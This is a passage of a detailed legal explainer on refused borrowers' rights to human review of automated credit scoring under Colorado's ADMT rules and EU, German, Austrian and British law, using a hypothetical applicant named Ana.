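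The definition of ADMT covers traditional points tables as well as machine learning. It includes any technology that processes personal data and computes a score to help someone make a decision about a person. One exception is for spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a small lender that calculates scores in an ordinary spreadsheet may not be covered.

A lender can't avoid Colorado's right to human review just by adding a person to the decision. In California, Ana would lose her right to appeal if a trained analyst properly reviewed her application before the refusal. In Colorado, she keeps her right if the score made a real difference to the analyst's decision.

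The law excludes technology for preventing fraud and verifying identity. If a fraud filter wrongly blocks an applicant, the applicant therefore has no right to a review, even though a person could often correct the mistake in a few minutes.

Colorado's law also covers decisions short of a refusal if they "materially" reduce access to a service. Unlike federal law, it has no exception for counteroffers that the applicant accepts. If Ana applied for $12,000 and accepted $8,000, she could probably ask for a review of the decision not to lend her the other $4,000.

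### The test of a meaningful review

The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The law adds four conditions:

- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand what the system is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output.

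The law doesn't define primary evidence, but Ana's hospital bills and payslips should qualify. A reviewer who looks only at her score would be relying on something the lender derived from other evidence.

The ban on defaulting to the model's output is weaker than the rule for employee health plans, which forbids reviewers to defer to the first decision. A reviewer who treats the model's output of 618 as probably right and demands strong reasons to depart from it is deferring to the model, but might not be defaulting to it.

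Together, these conditions describe an independent determination more than a reconsideration, although the law uses both "review" and "reconsideration". They don't specify what question the reviewer must answer. One reviewer might ask whether a loan to Ana would make money, and another whether her illness was so exceptional that the lender should ignore its cutoff. Both could comply with the law and reach different answers.

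### What Ana's refusal letter would add

A business must tell people that it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) before the technology influences a decision about them, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must also send the person an explanation of the decision and the technology's role in it. This explanation must say how to get more information and how to use the rights to correct data and ask for a review.

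Lenders already send federal refusal notices, and Colorado lets them use the same letter for both purposes. But the federal letter counts only if it also meets Colorado's requirements, so lenders can't simply go on sending what they send now. The first draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published on 11 August 2026, explains what they would have to add. Ana's letter might include this paragraph:

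"We used an automated scoring system in this decision. The first link shows the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The second link lets you use your rights under Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. You can request the personal data we used, correct anything inaccurate, and ask a trained person to review our decision, to the extent commercially reasonable."

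The draft would give some other people more information than it would give Ana. A landlord who rejected a tenant because of a risk score would have to disclose the score and name any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. A lender that relies on its federal notice would not have to follow those rules, so Ana still might not learn that the cutoff was 640. If she requested the data behind the decision, though, her lender would have to give her the final score and every input about her.

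A lender that sends a combined notice could also miss Colorado's 30-day deadline. Federal law gives lenders up to 90 days after a counteroffer to send a notice if the applicant doesn't accept it. A notice sent on day 90 would be too late in Colorado if the counteroffer itself was an adverse outcome.

The FCRA lets people correct errors in their credit reports but doesn't require the lender to reopen a refusal. The draft fills this gap in federal law. A lender that corrects an applicant's data must, on request, decide again using the correct data and send the applicant the result. This doesn't help Ana, whose data were right, but it requires no judgement about anyone's circumstances and could help many borrowers more than a human review would.

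### How a review would work

Under Rule 7.7 of the August draft, Ana would follow the link in her letter to a form where she could explain why she wanted a review, identify any information she disputed and add evidence. She could describe her hospital stay and attach the bills. Virginia's House Bill 999 would have required a person to be involved in her refusal, but it would not have given her this chance to respond.

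Her lender would then choose a reviewer. Whenever feasible, this must be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer must know enough about lending to understand the evidence and to recognise when more evidence would be useful. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer's decision, and the lender must protect the reviewer from retaliation. A bonus for upholding refusals would presumably break this rule.

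ADMT "may not assist" in the review, so the lender couldn't have a language model read Ana's letter and estimate her risk. A tool that only translates or summarises documents may fall outside the definition of ADMT, so the reviewer could perhaps use one on a bill in another language. The ban also seems to prevent the reviewer from running the model again without Ana's two late payments, even though a reviewer might reasonably want to know how she would have scored.

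The lender would have 10 days to confirm that it had received the request and 45 days to finish the review and reply. If it refused Ana on 2 March 2027 and she asked for a review a week later, she might not get an answer until 23 April, more than seven weeks after the refusal. The draft also requires businesses to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible. A bank could keep a customer's card limit unchanged while someone reviewed a planned cut, but a lender can't suspend a refusal without making the loan.

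The answer must state whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision and why, what type of review took place, and which factors the reviewer considered. The reasons must address the evidence the applicant sent. If Ana submitted hospital bills, a reply that said only that her score was too low would not comply.

The lender must also keep a record of who did the review, when, with what evidence and on what grounds. These records could help Ana enforce her lender's duty under Regulation B to consider evidence that her credit history is misleading. A written justification that left out her illness would be good evidence against the lender. Her Colorado form could also serve as her request under Regulation B.

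### Two tenants and a store card

The reviewer must first decide what type of review could change the result. If the system may have malfunctioned, the draft lets the reviewer have it corrected and rerun the decision. If the system lacked important information or used the wrong factors, or if the case involved an "atypical circumstance", the reviewer would probably have to weigh the applicant's own evidence.

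Three examples in the draft apply this rule. In the first, a property company uses a model to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income tenants. The company declines to renew one tenant's lease, and the tenant discovers that the data include alleged lease violations but omit the investigations that cleared the tenant of fault. Running the model again wouldn't help because the data would still omit those investigations, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence.

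In the second example, the tenant's data are correct and show a perfect payment record with no violations, but the company refuses to renew the lease. The reviewer suspects a fault and checks the system. If the company can't fix it, the reviewer must make a new decision based on the tenant's evidence.

In the third example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout. The store's model refuses the application, and the shopper asks for a review. The reviewer confirms the refusal after finding that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold. According to the draft, the reviewer does not have to look at the underlying evidence, because the system worked as expected.

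| Applicant | What the reviewer does | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant whose data omit the findings that cleared them | Weighs the new evidence | The evidence itself |
| Tenant with correct data and a perfect record | Checks the system, then decides afresh if the company can't fix it | A fault in the system, or the evidence |
| Shopper whose score is below the store card's threshold | Checks the system | Only a fault in the system |

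The store-card example is hard to reconcile with the law, under which a reviewer is supposed to consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Confirming a refusal because the score was too low looks very much like defaulting to that output.

The result can be defended better than it is in the draft. The shopper in the example doesn't seem to have sent any evidence, so the reviewer may have had little to consider, and a full review might have cost more than a store card was worth. But if the test is whether the system worked as expected, most refused borrowers would get only a technical check, because most lenders' models presumably work as designed most of the time.

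### Which treatment would Ana get?

Ana's lender would compare her to the shopper, because both applied for credit, the model worked properly in both cases, and both scored below the threshold. Ana would compare herself to the first tenant, because the model lacked an important fact and she can prove it.

The phrase "atypical circumstance" seems to fit her case, but the draft doesn't define it. Illness is a common reason for falling behind on bills, and in the invented example one in ten people with her score has a history like hers. Her lender could therefore argue that her situation is not atypical.

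She may not need to win that argument, because the draft lists a lack of "important relevant information" as a separate ground for considering an applicant's evidence, and her hospital stay fits it well. She should be treated like the tenant if she attaches the bills and explains how the illness led to the late payments, but she will probably be treated like the shopper if she only ticks a box to request a review.

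That would get someone to read her evidence, but the reviewer could still judge the loan too risky.

### What would be commercially reasonable?

The law doesn't define "commercially reasonable", so lenders could avoid the right altogether if they were free to interpret the phrase themselves. The August draft would make the lender prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. Several factors count, and none is decisive. They include the harm to the applicant and whether it is reversible, the likely value of the evidence, the type and cost of the review, the size of the business and the availability of qualified reviewers.

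Under the draft, a review is presumed reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, and the draft's examples treat housing as such a need. A business can overcome this presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result. Ana's car loan probably wouldn't qualify, since she can apply to another lender, but she would have a stronger case that the refusal harmed her if she needed the car to get to work.

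The cost depends on how long reviews take and how many people ask for one. At $50 an hour, a two-hour review costs $100. Ana's lender expects to gain $207 from correctly approving someone like her, so even with perfect reviewers, the reviews would pay for themselves only if at least 48% of requests came from people like her. If a review took half an hour, it would cost $25, and the required share would fall to 12%.

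A review could be commercially reasonable without making money, because the harm to the applicant also counts. For the earlier car lender with 10,000 applications, the 145 two-hour reviews would cost $14,500, or $1.45 per application, which the lender could easily afford. If half of the 2,900 refused applicants asked for a review, the cost would be $145,000, or $14.50 per application. The words "to the extent" suggest that a lender in this position could shorten its reviews, but not refuse them all.

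A store card is a harder case. If the store expected to make only $50 from a typical good customer, even a half-hour review would use up half of that. The store could reasonably argue for a brief check, and the draft would have been more convincing if its example had used this argument.

### What changed in October and November

The Colorado attorney general's office had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, according to its page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the revised draft is dated 6 October. It moved the human review rule from 7.7 to 8.7 and added a rule on when a model materially influences a decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the office had asked the public in its August draft to help choose between two tests for material influence.

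Crenshaw (2026), in comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, describes the version in the October draft. The state would presume that a model had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the model's output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. A business could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it had consistently applied a hard cut-off or that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

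The reference to hard cutoffs could matter a great deal to borrowers. A lender that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy could fairly argue that its model's score made no difference to those refusals, so those applicants might have no right to a review. Ana's lender might make the same argument about its cutoff of 640, but the argument should fail because the lender can't apply that cutoff until the model has produced a score.

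The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, the adopted presumption applies in hiring if the system produces something like a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The decision apparently no longer has to match the score. The employer can now use a mismatch as one kind of evidence to rebut the presumption.

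An employer can also defend itself by showing that the person who decided had independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. If the same test applies to lending, a lender that gave its analysts six minutes per refusal might struggle to meet it. A lender that refuses people automatically on the score alone can't use this defence.

The adopted rules keep the August draft's 10-day and 45-day deadlines for reviews and its ban on AI assistance. Businesses now have 15 days to answer a request for more information, whereas the draft required them to provide it immediately online or by phone and within 10 business days by post or email. The tenant and store-card examples come from the August draft, so borrowers and lenders should check the adopted text before relying on them.

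As of 3 December, according to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final.

### The lenders' objections

In September, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that businesses might have two months or less to comply once the state settled the rules. The attorney general then adopted the rules 43 days before the law was due to take effect. AFSA pointed out that even the simplest approach, adding a Colorado disclosure to the federal notice, would require lenders to write the disclosure, build it into their systems, coordinate with outside companies and train staff. A review system would also require qualified reviewers, access to evidence and new records.

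The Chamber asked for at least a year to comply, a grace period or a staged start. In a cover letter to the October draft, the attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that the statement doesn't bind the office and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The objection is fair, but it is a better argument for a delay than for weakening the right.

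Crenshaw also criticised the state for not estimating the rules' costs. The cost of setting up a review system is harder to estimate than the cost of each review, and it falls most heavily on small lenders. Lenders that already have analysts for doubtful applications, or staff who reconsider refusals by phone, have less to set up. They might still have to give those employees more authority, more training and a form for recording their reasons.

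The law poses less of a threat to instant credit. A lender can still approve or refuse applicants within seconds, because the review happens only after an adverse decision and only if the applicant asks. But a late reversal may not help the borrower much. For example, a shopper who wanted a discount on that day's purchase gains little from a store card that arrives six weeks later.

The Chamber's sharpest criticism was that the October presumption confused correlation with causation. Suppose an analyst and a model each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applicants even if the score has no effect on the analyst. A presumption based on agreement would cover all of these decisions. The adopted version no longer seems to depend on agreement, but it may cover even more decisions, because the analyst need only have seen the score. Still,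 a lender without evidence of the analyst's independent work would only have to send a fuller notice and perhaps conduct a review.

The Chamber also wanted the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria, such as threshold checks and "if-then" rules, arguing that they exercise no discretion. This exclusion would cover policy rules, such as an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy. If read broadly, it could also cover a points table with a cutoff, in which case Ana would lose her right. But that reading conflicts with the law, which lists scoring as one way a system can influence a decision.

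Crenshaw argued that the draft rule on human review went too far because the law requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. This omits the law's other three conditions, that the reviewer consider primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not default to it. Reviewers would have trouble weighing evidence or departing from the output if they had no time or if their managers had already told them what to decide.

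The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups asked for changes, citing the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### The case for stronger rules

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted joint comments asking the attorney general for stronger rules. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, also testified at the hearing.

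Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people need more than an invitation to appeal. To raise an objection that matters, they must first be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill therefore proposed reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers actually considered.

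Ana's experience supports this argument. She can write a useful request because her letter names late payments as the principal reason. An applicant whose letter mentions only "length of residence" may not know whether the lender thought the residence too short or had the wrong address, so they can't easily choose what evidence to send. They are more likely to send a request without evidence and get only a technical check.

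The Chamber's position on disclosure would make this problem worse. It wanted businesses to reveal only categories of data sources, such as public records, and not the names of particular companies. It also opposed giving people their final scores, because competitors or fraudsters might use them to work out how a model operates. The concern about scores seems overstated for lenders, since federal law already makes them disclose a credit score that they relied on in a refusal. The objection to naming every source is stronger, because a lender may not know where a data broker got its information. But a lender could easily name the company that gave it the data directly, which the Chamber suggested as a fallback.

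### Who can enforce the right?

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It creates no new right to sue, so if Ana's lender ignored her request, she could complain to the attorney general's office and hope that it acted.

If the attorney general thinks a business can fix a violation, he must normally notify the business and give it 60 days to do so before suing. He can skip this step if the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the requirement ends in 2030. A lender that overlooks one request can therefore fix the violation by conducting the review late. A lender that routinely sends form letters instead of reviewing evidence takes a bigger risk, but only if enough people complain for the attorney general's office to notice.

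The legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for this work in the first financial year, assuming that the new law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person would also handle hiring, housing, education and other decisions besides loans. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many businesses it has given time to correct violations. The law doesn't require businesses to report how many reviews they conduct or how many decisions they reverse, so these reports may show little about how the right works for borrowers.

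For now, the attorney general can't enforce the law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the resulting suspension of enforcement also covers that law's replacement. Staney reported on 3 December that a court order still prevented enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Unless the judge rules by 18 December, nobody will be able to enforce the right when it begins on 1 January.

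Ana could still request a review, and a lender that expected the state to win would be wise to conduct one. If the lender ignored her request, she could still sue under Regulation B, because the Colorado law does not take away her existing rights.

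## What rights do refused borrowers have in Europe and elsewhere?

In the European Union, two laws help refused borrowers get a person involved in the decision. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that software makes alone. A new Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply on 20 November 2026, also covers credit assessments in which software plays only a part. Britain, Quebec, South Africa and Brazil have rules closer to the GDPR's than to the directive's, and not all of them guarantee review by a person.

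### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that people don't have to invoke this right to benefit from it. Article 22 bans businesses from automating such a decision unless this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

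A business that relies on a contract or on consent must provide at least three safeguards:

- The person can obtain human intervention from the business.
- The person can express their point of view.
- The person can contest the decision.

A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same three.

Ana's lender would probably rely on the contract exception and argue that it couldn't process so many applications by hand. EU privacy regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines, so the argument might fail. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a business could automate a contractual decision even if a person could have made it. Ana would have the three safeguards under either wording.

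The GDPR doesn't define human intervention. The regulators' non-binding guidelines from 2018 recommend a reviewer who can change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. Such a review is close to an independent determination. But a lender that gave the reviewer less power would depart from the guidelines without contradicting the wording of the GDPR.

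The word "solely" leaves a bigger gap, because Article 22 would not apply if an analyst at the lender had studied Ana's file and refused her. Under the guidelines, a token human review doesn't count, but an applicant can rarely tell how carefully anyone read the file.

### When is a score itself the decision?

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

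The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw that borrowers could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could avoid its duties by saying the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

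The CJEU tested the score against the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the term, and the court held that it was broad enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so it did.

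A bureau that calculates a score is therefore making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The CJEU supported this reading by pointing out, as the Wiesbaden judges had, that nobody would owe OQ an explanation of the score if it were only a preparatory step.

Under the ruling, a bureau in SCHUFA's position may produce credit scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. German law at the time regulated the use of scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it validly authorised bureaus to create them. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, noting that SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis if the German provision was incompatible with EU law.

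The ruling prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 by having a bank employee confirm whatever the bureau's score implies. But it helps borrowers less than it seems to, because the right to human intervention then applies against the bureau, and nobody at SCHUFA can approve a loan. A person there could correct an entry or recalculate the score, which would help someone with wrong data more than it would help Ana.

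Ana's lender calculated her score itself and refused her automatically, so she wouldn't need the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling might matter if the lender added an analyst who refused nearly everyone below 640. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the score would arguably still be the decision. But a national court might not go that far, because there is less of a gap in legal protection when one company both calculates the score and makes the loan. The CJEU also set no threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so it is unclear whether a lender still does if its analysts override one refusal in ten.

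### What must a company explain?

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman identified as CK a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It did so because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes her long attempt to find out why.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Oddly, the information it gave her indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done its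 duty, so CK sued again.

The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who recommended that the company disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also recommended that the company give her a list of scores produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosures.

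The CJEU instead requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand it. A company must still give an explanation if its model is complicated.

The court derived this from the purpose of the safeguards. People can't usefully state their view or contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The court also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Ana's lender could tell her that lower card balances would have got her past the cutoff, an explanation her American refusal letter would not have to include.

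Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. The CJEU also held that a country can't settle the question in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret.

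### The new right to a human assessment

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, lets a borrower obtain human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The assessment does not have to be "solely" automated. Almost every modern lender uses a score, so this right covers most applications, including those that an analyst decides.

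| | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by software | Makes the decision alone | Plays any part in the credit assessment |
| Explanation | Yes, through a separate right of access | Yes, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| Chance to state one's view | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge | Contest the decision | Request a review of both the assessment and the decision |
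| Must the lender mention the right when it refuses? | Not expressly | Yes |

The directive covers credit of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It also covers buy now, pay later plans, in which a third party finances a purchase, often without interest. The European Parliament and Council let countries exempt some small or free loans from rules on advertising and information, but the preamble doesn't extend this exemption to the credit assessment. A shopper refused €60 of credit for a pair of shoes can therefore ask for a person to review the decision. Colorado requires lenders to provide a review only where it is commercially reasonable, but the directive has no such limit. A half-hour review could easily cost the lender more than it would earn from financing the shoes.

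The European refusal notice is a clear improvement on the American one. If the assessment is based on automated processing, the lender must, without delay, tell the applicant so, mention the "right to human assessment" and explain how to contest the decision. It must also refer the applicant to debt advice where relevant.

The right applies when an assessment "involves" automated processing, but the duty to mention it in the notice applies when the assessment is "based on" such processing. A lender whose analysts make the final decision might argue that it must provide the review but need not mention the right in the notice. The argument is weak because countries must separately ensure that consumers know about the right.

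### Does "review" mean a fresh decision?

The directive doesn't define "review". Unlike Colorado's law, it doesn't require the reviewer to have training or the authority to override the model's output, and it doesn't forbid the reviewer to default to that output. It also sets no deadline. A lender could try to satisfy it by checking whether the software worked.

Merely checking the score seems too little, because the consumer can request a review of the decision as well as the assessment. The consumer's right to state a view would also be pointless if nobody could act on it. The refusal notice has to mention a right to human *assessment*, which suggests that a person assesses the applicant and doesn't merely inspect the software.

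It is less clear whether the reviewer must be free to ignore the cutoff, and the CJEU hasn't ruled on the question. A lender could argue that a reviewer who weighs Ana's evidence and still refuses her under the 640 threshold has reconsidered her application, because the directive gives nobody a right to a loan. The better reading is probably that the reviewer must be able to reach a different decision, because otherwise the process would hardly count as a review.

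Other parts of Article 18 will make reviewers cautious. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations as the agreement requires. A lender that approves someone after a careless assessment can't later cancel the loan or change it to the borrower's disadvantage, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

These rules don't oblige the lender to refuse Ana. People with her score repay 88% of the time, which is likely in the ordinary sense. The law doesn't set her lender's limit of 9.1%, which is the point at which loans stop making money. A nervous reviewer could still cite the duty to prevent over-indebtedness to uphold a refusal, and it would be hard to prove that this wasn't the real reason.

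### A problem with the hospital bills

Under Article 18(3), a credit assessment must not include the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strongly, such as health data. Ana's hospital bills, her best evidence in Colorado, may therefore be useless in the EU. She can tell the reviewer about her illness, because her right to state her view isn't restricted, but the reviewer probably can't base a new assessment on it.

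Lenders and insurers usually use illness against applicants. According to a resolution in the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the legal affairs committee of Germany's parliament, people who have recovered from cancer often face refusals or higher prices. The resolution calls on the government for a law that would let them not disclose the disease after a medically justified period, as France, Belgium and several other countries already do.

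Ana could leave the illness out and provide payslips showing that her income fell for two months and then recovered. These are evidence of her economic circumstances, which the lender is supposed to consider. They wouldn't show why her income fell, but the case for lending to her depends on the trouble being temporary, and payslips can show that fairly well.

In the EU, she might not need a review, because the directive doesn't allow lenders to assess people on their credit history alone and requires them to use information about income and expenses. Her American lender calculated her score of 618 only from her credit report. An EU lender would have had to look at her recovered income before refusing her. This requirement could help more people than the right to a review, since borrowers don't have to ask for it.

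### How countries have put the directive into law

A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. Countries had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. France adopted its law in September 2025. A borrower generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so borrowers in a country that is late don't have the new right, although the GDPR still protects them.

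Germany missed the directive's deadline for passing a national law. According to Omlor's article on the reform, *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*, parliament passed the law on 17 April 2026. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's official gazette, on 18 May. The law still took effect on the right day, but lenders had six months to prepare instead of the twelve provided for in the directive. iff (2026), a Hamburg research institute that studies financial services, called the German law considerably late but thought the stricter credit assessment could help prevent over-indebtedness.

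Of the many laws Germany amended to implement the directive, two matter most to a refused applicant. Under the civil code, a lender must tell an applicant about a refusal without delay and, where appropriate, refer them to debt advice. The committee put the right to human evaluation in a new section 37a of the federal data protection act. This section also replaces the scoring provision that the Wiesbaden court had doubted. It expressly covers both creating and using scores, so it addresses the SCHUFA ruling as well as the directive.

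The committee's text gives a person affected by a score-based decision the right to contest it, to state their view and to obtain a decision by a natural person ("Entscheidung einer natürlichen Person"). This is clearer than the directive's "review", because someone who has to make a decision can't just confirm that the software worked. However, the text doesn't forbid the human decision-maker to defer to the score, and it sets no standard for the decision.

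The German right may be too narrow in another respect. It depends on a score, an estimate of the probability of some future behaviour. Suppose software refuses Ana under a policy rule because her rent takes up more than 40% of her income. Section 37a might not apply because no score is involved. The directive, however, covers any automated processing in the assessment. It also requires full harmonisation, so countries can't offer less or more protection than it does on the points it covers. A German court would probably try to interpret the national law to fit the directive.

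Section 37a also restricts what goes into a score. In the committee's text, companies can't use age, sex, name, address, social network data or payments into and out of bank accounts. They must tell people on request which data and criteria they used and how they weighted the most influential ones. The far-right AfD objected that these limits would make scores less informative. It predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of the banned data to get better terms, since the GDPR allows automated decisions with consent. The objection has some merit, because consent is a separate exception with its own conditions, but a borrower who consented would still have the GDPR's three safeguards.

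The committee expected few people to use the right. It estimated that handling challenges to score-based decisions would cost businesses €170,000 a year. At the €58.40 an hour it assumed for answering information requests, that would pay for about 2,900 hours, or about 1,450 two-hour reviews, in a country of more than 80 million people. It also assumed that the section affects about a dozen companies. Germany has far more lenders than that, so the committee was presumably thinking of credit bureaus, and the true cost could be much higher.

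Austria's new consumer credit act took effect on the same day as Germany's. The Arbeiterkammer's *Neues Verbraucherkredit-Gesetz schützt Konsument:innen vor Schuldenfallen!* (2026), a statement by the chamber that represents Austrian employees, welcomed the act's ban on lending where there is doubt about repayment. Read strictly, the ban would leave a reviewer less room than the directive, which requires repayment to be "likely", because there is some doubt about nearly every loan. The retailers' association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) supported protecting consumers from excessive debt but warned of high administrative costs just before the Christmas season.

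### A fine in Hamburg and a ban in Finland

Regulators have mostly acted on how lenders explain refusals and which data they use. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 over automated decisions on credit cards. The company's software had refused several customers with good credit, and the company didn't give them adequate reasons when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated and had improved its procedures.

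The authority punished the company for explaining its decisions badly, not for automating them. The case fits the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer with good credit who gets no reasons can't tell whether the software used wrong data, applied a rule they didn't know about, or failed.

The Finnish case is older and came under discrimination law. In 2015 a man applied to the lender Svea Ekonomi for credit to buy building materials online, and the company refused him on the basis of a statistical score that used his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He had no record of payment defaults, and the company hadn't examined his income. He scored too low as a Finnish-speaking man in a rural area, but would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

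Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found discrimination in 2018. It banned the company from continuing the practice and set a €100,000 fine if it disobeyed. The tribunal objected that the company had judged the man by how people in the same groups had behaved rather than by his own finances.

This principle can't be applied to everything a scoring model does, because every score is a statistic about a group. Ana's 618 means that 12% of people with similar records default, but it doesn't show whether she will. Her score reflects what she did with her own debts, while the Finnish applicant's reflected characteristics that he had not chosen and that the law protects. Svea Ekonomi could comply by changing its data, without having a person look at anyone's application. Germany's section 37a would now ban three of the four factors the company used, but it doesn't mention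 the fourth, mother tongue.

### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores count as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand, disregard and override their output. Lenders must assign this oversight to trained, competent staff who have the necessary authority. Lenders must also tell applicants that they use such a system and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

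None of this gives Ana a right to have someone look at her refusal. A lender could comply with the oversight rules by having a team monitor the model's performance, investigate strange results and stop the model if it fails, even if the team never reads an individual file.

The Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. But this right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the Consumer Credit Directive does for most consumer loans. The Act's right could be more useful for mortgages and loans above €100,000, which the directive doesn't cover.

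The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Even then, some lenders may not be affected, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and a traditional points table may be too simple to qualify. The directive's right to human intervention applies whether a lender uses such a system or a points table.

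### Britain lifts the ban and keeps the safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British lenders have been able to automate a refusal on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, rather than needing one of Article 22's three exceptions. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

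In exchange, the lender must inform people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ana would lose little from the change, because she wants a person to reconsider her refusal and doesn't object to software making the first decision. She might also be able to use more evidence than in the EU. The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't apply in Britain, so with her explicit consent a human reviewer could probably consider her hospital bills.

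The safeguards still apply only to decisions that software makes alone. The Act defines these as decisions without "meaningful human involvement", and businesses must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and if they set a low standard, a lender could avoid the safeguards by having an employee glance at each refusal. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, so it is uncertain whether a borrower in Britain could treat a credit bureau's score as a decision in its own right.

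### Quebec, South Africa and Brazil

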